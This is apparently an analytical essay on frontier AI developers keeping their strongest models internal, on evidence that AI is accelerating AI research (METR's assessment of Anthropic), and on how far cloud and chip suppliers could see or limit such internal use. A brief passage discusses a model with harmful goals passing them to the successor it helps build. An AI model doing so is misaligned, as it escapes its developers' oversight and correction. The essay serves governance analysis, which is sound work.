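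An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more security work.

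Anonymous sources are hard to weigh, and alarmed employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Reports of a debate also don't show that a decision was made. But neither reply, as Mills reports it, disputes that much stronger models exist internally. If OpenAI's new requirements slow releases but not internal use, released models will fall further behind internal ones.

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a model with harmful goals may do the most damage while it is building its successor, because it can pass those goals on. Delaying public release does nothing to prevent this, though the essay accepts that a delay probably reduces the near-term risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse a model.

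### Reasons to withhold and reasons to release

Safety isn't the only reason to keep a model inside. The competitive motive that Stix and colleagues described in 2025 could, they thought, keep some of the most advanced systems inside the company for their whole working lives. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, explains why the costs of release could rise while the benefits fall. (Patel, a podcaster, wants a rule that would tie internal use to release.)

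Releasing a model takes people and time that could go into the next one. Staff must build filters against misuse, design the product and arrange secure hosting with outside cloud companies, and lawyers and publicists have to prepare. Customers also expect a model to be good at things like slides and animated videos, which takes extra training that a model for AI research doesn't need. Patel therefore expects the lag between internal use and release to lengthen, and adds that even a constant lag would mean a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up.

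Rivals can also use a released model for their own research, or train their models on its outputs to copy its abilities, which is called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes this help to rivals as plausibly the biggest drawback of release, though not big enough to justify withholding a model. A developer can reduce the problem and still release the model. According to the essay, Anthropic has begun to add safeguards that block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If they work, customers get a model that is less useful for that research than the one Anthropic's staff have, so the gap remains after release on the task that matters most for the feedback loop.

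Public reaction might also discourage developers from releasing models. Patel thinks AI systems that can do some white-collar jobs from start to finish may be only a year or two away. If each release seemed to threaten another group of workers, voters and governments might turn against the developer, while private research would attract less attention. Patel also argues that the leading company would expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more of its current models.

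Acting on that last calculation would strain the company's finances. A developer has to pay for chips, electricity and staff long before it reaches superintelligence, and a model that only does research brings in no money directly. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its shareholders can now compare its sales with those of its competitors every quarter. Waiting also loses sales, because customers who can't buy one company's best model can buy a nearly equal one that a competitor has released.

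Even rivals can be valuable customers. Liberty cites a report that Meta, which develops its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. The employees who spoke to Mills seem to take the revenue incentive seriously, since they feared that executives would choose profit over safety and release models that should stay internal.

Releases in 2026 mostly support the view that developers still want to sell their models. OpenAI sold Astra even though Sottiaux, the head of Codex, described it as the company's biggest advantage. OpenAI was probably willing to do this because it was already using a newer model internally, or soon would be, and so gave up much less than Sottiaux's remark suggests. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview but released a public model of the same class within four months.

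Developers also release models quickly. By early September, OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra within the year. Frequent releases limit how long any one model is available only inside the company, but they don't close the gap, because the developer can have a better unreleased model each time it releases one.

Mills reports that some people in the industry want a compromise in which the most capable models remain inside the top companies, which could offer outside access through products for business, science and mathematics. The developer would then earn money from a model that nobody else could use freely, so the incentive to sell would no longer be an incentive to release the model.

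### What outsiders cannot observe

Outsiders know most of this only because a company or its employees chose to tell them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what is going on inside AI developers. It proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power, but not the gap between internal and public models.

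Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5 and has a section on how it treats unreleased models. Readers can learn from such a report that a model exists and how risky its maker thinks it is, but they can't try the model or check the claims against a customer's experience.

METR saw more than any customer could, but its researchers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. The worry that rivals will learn from a release evidently extends to facts about the models.

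METR's chart covers only Anthropic. For OpenAI, the public evidence consists of Sottiaux's post, the company's announcements and what employees tell reporters, none of which gives a score for an internal model on a known date. There isn't enough evidence to assume that the gap at OpenAI or Google is also about five points.

Leaving out unreleased models can change what an observer concludes about the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in ability with Mythos and otherwise steady progress at the old rate, an explanation that someone could defend by looking only at the released models. METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed. dprkay finds that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, to about 1.6 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite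 well.

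## How a developer's own models speed up its research

Anthropic's models have been improving faster since late 2025, by almost any way of fitting the trend. METR believes most of the current speedup comes from the models themselves, which now help build their successors. If METR is right, the research feedback loop has already started, and a developer with enough money and chips could run it just as well without ever selling a model.

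### One turn of the loop

AI research follows a fairly regular cycle. A researcher has an idea, turns it into code, runs an experiment and works out what the result means. Ideas that work go into the next large training run, and the resulting model helps with the next round of research.

Most of the ideas are small. Someone suspects that a different mix of training data, or a change to the arithmetic inside the model, would let it learn more from the same amount of computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic sometimes calls a successful change a "compute multiplier," because it has the same effect as more chips. A multiplier of two lets a developer train an equally good model with half the computing. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.)

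AI has changed coding more than any other step in research. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output had been flat for four years before it began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Claude now writes much of the code, while engineers direct and review it. Anthropic warns that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because more code is not necessarily better code.

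When code takes less time to write, researchers run experiments they would otherwise have skipped. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments once went undone because the code for them could take two days to write, and that people now test many more of their ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The experiments still have to wait for chips, and a developer that rents its chips depends on other companies for them.

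Models' skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results is harder to judge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill gave a model no advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. By the same measure, models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

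METR got less favorable results with the tests described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one test that required judgment, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, but a new research direction may take months to prove right or wrong.

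Epoch AI found something similar in November when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, which is mostly research about AI. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models recycled existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That would be a serious flaw in a feedback loop, because a model that can't tell when other work is better than its own will pass on its mistakes unless somebody catches them.

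These results conflict less than they seem to. Jaffe and Sherburn could score efficiency only because their problems had measurable goals, so the model had to find a way to reach them quickly. Someone who designs an evaluation first has to decide what is worth knowing. METR and Epoch AI also tested publicly available models, and a developer's unreleased models may be better at making that decision.

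People remain most clearly in charge of the last step, training the next model. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of that process (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" which suggested that AI might soon do so.

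### Whether the loop accelerates or fades

Better models speed up research, but research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the feedback loop doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare these two effects using a single number, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing, and cumulative research input is all the research effort so far.

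Suppose that AI does all the research. Once software efficiency has doubled, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the one before it. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research, and at twice the speed it takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. Progress accelerates when *r* is above one and fades when it is below.

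The difference adds up quickly. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took three months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 19 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | More than 13 years |

The assumption that AI does all the work is a strong one, because in 2026 people still do part of it, and better software doesn't add to the chips that experiments need. Suppose that doubling the software's efficiency made research only 1.4 times as fast because people and chips held it back. By the same arithmetic, *r* would then have to be above about 2 for progress to accelerate. Partial automation can still speed research up a good deal, but research is then much less likely to keep speeding up by itself.

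Eth and Davidson conclude that the evidence on past AI research suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means *r* could well be above one. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed simulation of the same idea adds an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and a ceiling on how efficient software can become. It doesn't independently confirm that conclusion about *r*, however, because both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

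Estimates of *r* are weak because nobody can measure research input directly. A researcher can count the people in a field, or its papers, but developers were also buying far more chips in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from more people and how much from more experiments. All of the data also come from human researchers. The model's conclusion reverses when *r* crosses one, and the data probably can't distinguish 1.2 from 0.7 with much confidence. *r* may also change as the easy ideas run out.

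It also matters which part of the software is improving. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every pairing of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true at frontier developers, an AI that can only rewrite training code is working on the smaller source of efficiency gains, and the loop would have to produce better data as well. Patel and Han's models were tiny by frontier standards, though, and they tested them mainly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions.

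The time it takes to train a model also limits the speed-up. Eth and Davidson point out that training a model from scratch takes months and that experiments are often expensive, although they think there may be ways around both problems. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, a developer could use one model to help build the next only four times a year, however capable the models were. In practice, developers can improve a model they have already trained, so some improvements take less time.

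Stix and colleagues, in the Apollo Research report on internal deployment, suppose that the efficiency of AI software normally triples in a year, and that automated research raises this to a ninefold gain. The developer would then make a year's ordinary progress in six months, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in succession. They describe the change as a tripling. The yearly gain does triple, but the pace of progress, measured as the exponential growth rate, only doubles. Tripling the pace would mean a 27-fold gain each year. When METR writes that progress has doubled, it means that the pace has doubled, as in the Apollo example.

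### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

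Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa explains that METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The estimate then ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

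The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making the later rise look too steep, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation would mean that the acceleration is smaller than it appears.

METR therefore didn't base its conclusion on the index alone. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Unreleased models raised this estimate as well, since an earlier one that left out the newest of them was about 1.7 times. Few people had expected such a large speedup. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted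 only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. In the main estimate, the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of that increase would mean that AI alone raised it to about 1.7 times. METR calls the 80 percent figure a guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

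Timing makes the cause harder to work out. A model that staff start using in February can't improve one that is already in training, and staff need time to learn what the new model is good for. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a new model affects progress. If so, the speed of research in the autumn of 2026 partly reflects models from the spring, and the effect of the newest internal models is not yet visible.

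Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of what a skeptic would want to see from the published assessment, including the details of bottlenecks, key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. METR says in its redaction summary that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

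Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the company's stated grounds of keeping useful details from rivals. That commercial concern is reasonable but somewhat awkward, because the more AI speeds up the research, the more sensitive the evidence becomes.

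Other aspects of the process limit how much readers can rely on the assessment. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions. However, METR took no payment, kept control of its conclusions, and published some that were unwelcome.

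The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just under two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this in November.

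### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report gains far larger than twofold. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model was speeding up their own work about 12-fold as of October. METR gave the polls little weight.

Both numbers could still be right. Cotra calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for the company's overall progress to double. Capability depends on both training compute and compute multipliers, so its growth is the sum of theirs. If the two had been growing equally fast and only the multipliers sped up, the multipliers would have to grow three times as fast to double the total. If the multipliers had already been growing twice as fast as compute, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

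Finding a multiplier takes both labor and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. If the computing for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to become 4 to 9 times as productive for discoveries to come 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's figure to about 10. This is more like each researcher doing ten days' work every day than like having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way.

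The estimate of ten is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate depends heavily on using square roots. If output depended more on labor, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, discoveries could come three times as fast with labor less than five times as productive. The polls are also weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without help.

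METR had reached that view of surveys well before the Anthropic study. In a note on its own survey about AI tools, METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, and thinks their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the company had counted one missing reply as a "no." METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

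A later Anthropic survey, which put the productivity gain from Mythos at four times, met similar doubts. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research wanted to know what respondents were asked and how long they spent on their answers. It also wanted senior figures such as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity.

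The speedup can also be estimated from the amount of code written, which doesn't require asking anyone's opinion. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of its researchers. As an illustration, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, in the square-root form that Cotra uses, then eight times the code with nothing else changed would give about 2.8 times the research. But Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as those people wrote before 2025. Anthropic's own caveat gives reason to doubt that, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

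The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate while each new idea takes more work to find, so Cotra concludes that AI's contribution must keep increasing just to hold progress at twice the old pace. If it increases faster than that, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require the feedback loop to overcome diminishing returns many times in a row, and one year of data from one company can't establish that it will.

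### Explanations without a feedback loop

AI progress has sped up before, when models were too weak to have caused the speed-up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. This was roughly when developers adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and began using much more reinforcement learning.

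In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist uses this history to challenge the usual reading of METR's assessment. The 2024 speedup was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast, a change visible in public data without access to internal models. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

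This explanation could help account for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, because OpenAI's speedup came well before October 2025 and so raises the earlier rate in that comparison. It is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has sustained the faster pace since then. The index can't show which is right, because both explanations are consistent with a steady rise at about twice the old rate. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

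If reinforcement learning is responsible, the gains may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three of the four measures it checked. The exception was based on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress there didn't accelerate. In discussing Anthropic, METR similarly concedes that the doubling might hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade.

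OpenAI has published measurements of pretraining loss, which largely avoid this problem. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning and teaches a model to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has never seen. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of two means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A company that only got better at training models for tests would not lower its models' pretraining loss.

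In November OpenAI released figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which it had tested on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by roughly 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

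The recent figures show an abrupt change in the basic training of OpenAI's models, but a fall in loss that is seven times as fast does not mean that the models became useful seven times as fast. Models with similar loss can differ in ability, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows with two of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

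A backlog of unused research and computing power could also produce an abrupt change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another pseudonymous LessWrong thread, points out that the break coincides with Spud, a model from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied everything its researchers had learned, and used the computing power it had accumulated. Five or six months would have been enough for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

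gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat. It needs no help from AI at all. It also makes a prediction, because a backlog runs out: once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare computing, its losses should go back to falling slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects something very different. Pachocki thinks that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

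## What separately owned chip and cloud suppliers could still limit

A model used only inside the company that developed it still runs on chips in a data center, and most frontier developers get much of their computing power from other companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Supporters of separation can fairly reply that a developer this dependent on suppliers cannot do whatever it likes in private, and that separation would give those suppliers interests of their own.

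### Suppliers as a check

Suppose separate companies design the chips, run the data centers and train the model. If the developer gets far ahead of its rivals, the cloud company earns only its fees, whereas a parent company that owned the developer would share in the gains. The cloud company also has a lot to lose, because its other customers include those rivals and because a developer with a decisive advantage would no longer have to honor its contracts. An independent supplier therefore has more reason to ask what its largest customer is doing. It can raise its prices, decline to add capacity or, at the extreme, shut off the machines.

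Suppliers have the most power over an AI developer's growth. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising about fourfold a year. If suppliers sold the company no additional capacity for a year and prices stayed the same, it would end the year with roughly a quarter of the capacity it would otherwise have had, while its rivals kept growing. Chip makers have less power than cloud companies because they lose most of their control over a chip once they sell it.

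So far, though, suppliers seem to care mainly about revenue. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centers to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to a summary of Epoch AI's research by clawdbytes (2026). Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If xAI will rent to a direct rival, a supplier with no model of its own is unlikely to refuse such a customer.

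If only one cloud supplier refused to serve the developer, the developer would switch to another. Suppliers could do more by refusing together, but competitors that agree to boycott a customer risk breaking antitrust law.

### Losing a parent company

Separation would most affect developers that belong to a cloud company. Google decides internally how many chips its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its computing among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products. After a divestiture, the laboratory would pay market prices, and its purchases would appear in the accounts of two companies.

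A laboratory's place in the queue for computing may matter more than the price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and that the industry still wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand. During a shortage, a cloud company can serve its own laboratory first. A draft bill by Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, would ban common ownership and shared staff. It would also end volume discounts and free credits and, when capacity is scarce, forbid cloud companies to favor customers they have invested in.

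Anthropic and OpenAI already rent computing power from other companies, so they would lose discounts and perhaps some favors from their investors. They might also gain, because chips that Google now reserves for Gemini would go on the open market, where any developer with enough money could rent them for a model it never releases.

The draft has two exemptions that matter for private use. The first covers data centers that a company builds for its own use, and Ramzanali gives Meta's as an example. The second lets a cloud company keep AI models that it uses "solely to improve operations" and does not sell. This is presumably meant for models that manage cooling and scheduling, but a cloud company might also try to claim it for a model that does research on data-center software.

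### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it meters how many chips each customer has and for how many hours. It can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data moves between them and in and out of the building. Encryption can hide the contents of that traffic but not its volume or timing.

An engineer could learn a good deal from these measurements about what kind of job is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync and constantly exchange updates, so internal traffic is heavy and power use rises and falls across many machines at once. A model that answers requests usually runs as many separate copies, each on a few chips, and its load tends to rise and fall with its users' working day.

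A job's purpose is much harder to detect. A copy of the model that answers a customer's question and a copy that writes code for the developer's researchers do the same kind of computation. Customers' requests often pass through the developer's own servers first, so in both cases the cloud company sees traffic from the developer. Demand that never drops at night is only weak evidence of research agents, because customers run agents overnight too. Reinforcement learning makes even training and serving harder to tell apart, since the model has to produce a huge number of attempts to learn from.

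The usual terms of cloud computing also keep the provider out of the customer's systems. The draft bill borrows the US government's standard definition of rented infrastructure, under which the provider manages the hardware and the customer controls the operating systems, storage and applications. Hospitals and banks rely on the same arrangement to protect their records.

A cloud company that also resells the developer's model, as Amazon does with Claude, knows more because it handles some of the customers' requests itself. Separation would probably remove this source of information, since Ramzanali's draft would stop cloud companies from making AI models available to customers.

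Power figures have a similar limit. When OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, Epoch AI could convert it into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, but not determine how much of that computing capacity was used to develop OpenAI's next model.

Regulators could ask cloud companies to report more. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. Ramzanali would keep the identity checks and drop the reports, which civil society groups had criticized as impractical and unrelated to proven risks. Even the full proposal would not have covered an American developer using a finished model for research.

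### The conflict with equal treatment

A non-discrimination duty makes it harder for a supplier to refuse work it considers dangerous. The draft bill forbids cloud companies from discriminating among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. Suppose a cloud company concludes that a developer is using a private model to automate its research, and declines to renew the contract. Under the draft, the developer could sue for three times its losses and point out that a drug company with just as many chips got a renewal. A court would then have to decide whether the two are similarly situated. Given that risk, a cloud company with no commercial reason to refuse would probably renew.

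The draft leaves some room for refusal. Cloud companies would have to publish their policies on denying service, so one of them could announce that it won't host automated AI research without an outside safety audit, and apply that to every developer. Ramzanali says the duty protects customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use," and a cloud company could argue that unaudited research automation is not reasonable. But that phrase is missing from the clause that would become law. The cloud company would also have trouble telling which customers followed its policy.

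Another clause bars cloud companies from using non-public information about a customer's activity for business decisions, except to provide or improve their cloud services. This information includes patterns in power and traffic. It is unclear whether turning a customer away counts as providing the service.

Other parts of the draft would make a refusal less effective. Cloud companies would have to help customers move their data to a competitor and could not charge them for taking it out. These rules are meant for small companies that want to leave an abusive provider, but they would help a rejected frontier developer just as much. Each cloud company would also have less power to restrain a customer as separation made the market more competitive.

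Congress could add a safety exemption to the duty, but it would have to define the work a cloud company may refuse and give the company a way to find out who is doing it. The company would then be inspecting its customers' internal use of AI, which separation alone doesn't require.

### Moving chips from customers to research

Even a supplier that is free to refuse a developer can do so only when the developer asks for something, such as a new contract, a renewal or more chips. Between those requests, the developer decides how to use the chips it already has.

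Suppose a developer has rented 100,000 chips for three years at $2 per chip-hour and earns $5 for every chip-hour it uses to serve customers (all figures are illustrative). It then closes one product, lowers the usage limits on another and gives 30,000 of the chips to its researchers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips for research experiments | 30,000 | 60,000 |
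| Chips training the next model | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Yearly rent | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $2.63 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Revenue minus rent | $0.88 billion | −$0.44 billion |

The researchers now have twice as many chips, although the developer has bought nothing, signed no new contract, and pays the same bill. The cloud company may notice less outside traffic, but that could have many ordinary causes. A competition authority has no merger to review and no refusal of supply to investigate.

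Moving these chips to research reduces the developer's sales, which turns its surplus into a shortfall of $440 million a year before salaries. Separation limits the developer somewhat here, because a rich parent company can support an unprofitable laboratory for years, while an independent developer has to persuade outside investors to cover the shortfall. But if the developer moved only 20,000 chips, its revenue would still exactly cover the rent, and its researchers would have two-thirds more computing than before.

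Outsiders have little information about how developers divide their chips. Epoch AI relies on press reports to separate Anthropic's spending on research computing from its spending on other computing. Anthropic has published figures for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research took about 12 percent of the company's research computing that week, and safety work took about 6 percent. Both are shares of research computing, so they don't show how much computing went to customers.

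Anthropic also plans for embedded evaluators to monitor measurements like these. These outside assessors would have nearly as much access as employees, so they could see computing capacity being moved from customers to research, which the cloud company would miss.

### How much computing limits research

A supplier's refusal matters more if researchers can't do without additional chips. Economists describe the relationship with a production function:

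Y = [*a*K^*p* + (1 − *a*)L^*p*]^(1/*p*)

Y is research output, K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labor by people or AI, and *a* sets the weight of computing. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *p*), measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is high if better researchers can make up for missing chips by designing fewer, cleverer experiments, and low if every idea needs a large test no matter how good it is.

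Let *a* be 0.5 and let K and L both start at 1, so that output is also 1. Suppose computing stays fixed while AI adds labor without limit. When *p* is negative, L^*p* shrinks towards zero as L grows, so output can never exceed *a*^(1/*p*). At an elasticity of 0.5, *p* is −1 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2. At an elasticity of 0.8, *p* is −0.25 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−4), or 16. The table shows how output grows as it approaches the ceiling.

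| Elasticity | *p* | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

(When *p* is exactly zero, the formula becomes K^*a* L^(1−*a*), the square-root form that Cotra uses.)

The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity, and would already be 512 at an elasticity of 0.9. But the values in the rows are fairly close at ten times the labor, which is about where Cotra puts Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's recent speedup is therefore weak evidence about whether a hard limit lies ahead.

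The ceiling also rises in proportion to K. A supplier that refuses to expand a developer's fleet keeps the ceiling down only if the developer has no other chips to reassign. The developer in the example above doubled its ceiling by reassigning chips that had been serving customers.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace staff with computing should respond by buying a lot more computing per employee, and the strength of the response gives the elasticity. They estimated it at 2.58, well above one, which would mean that a fixed amount of computing puts no ceiling on research.

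Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Realistic tests take more computing as models grow, so researchers may need a certain number of near-frontier experiments rather than a certain amount of computing. To account for this, they divided research computing by the computing used to train the company's models, and their new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

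If the elasticity is above one, AI could keep accelerating research without more chips, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below one, AI could do this only if each improvement in algorithms made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause explosive progress.

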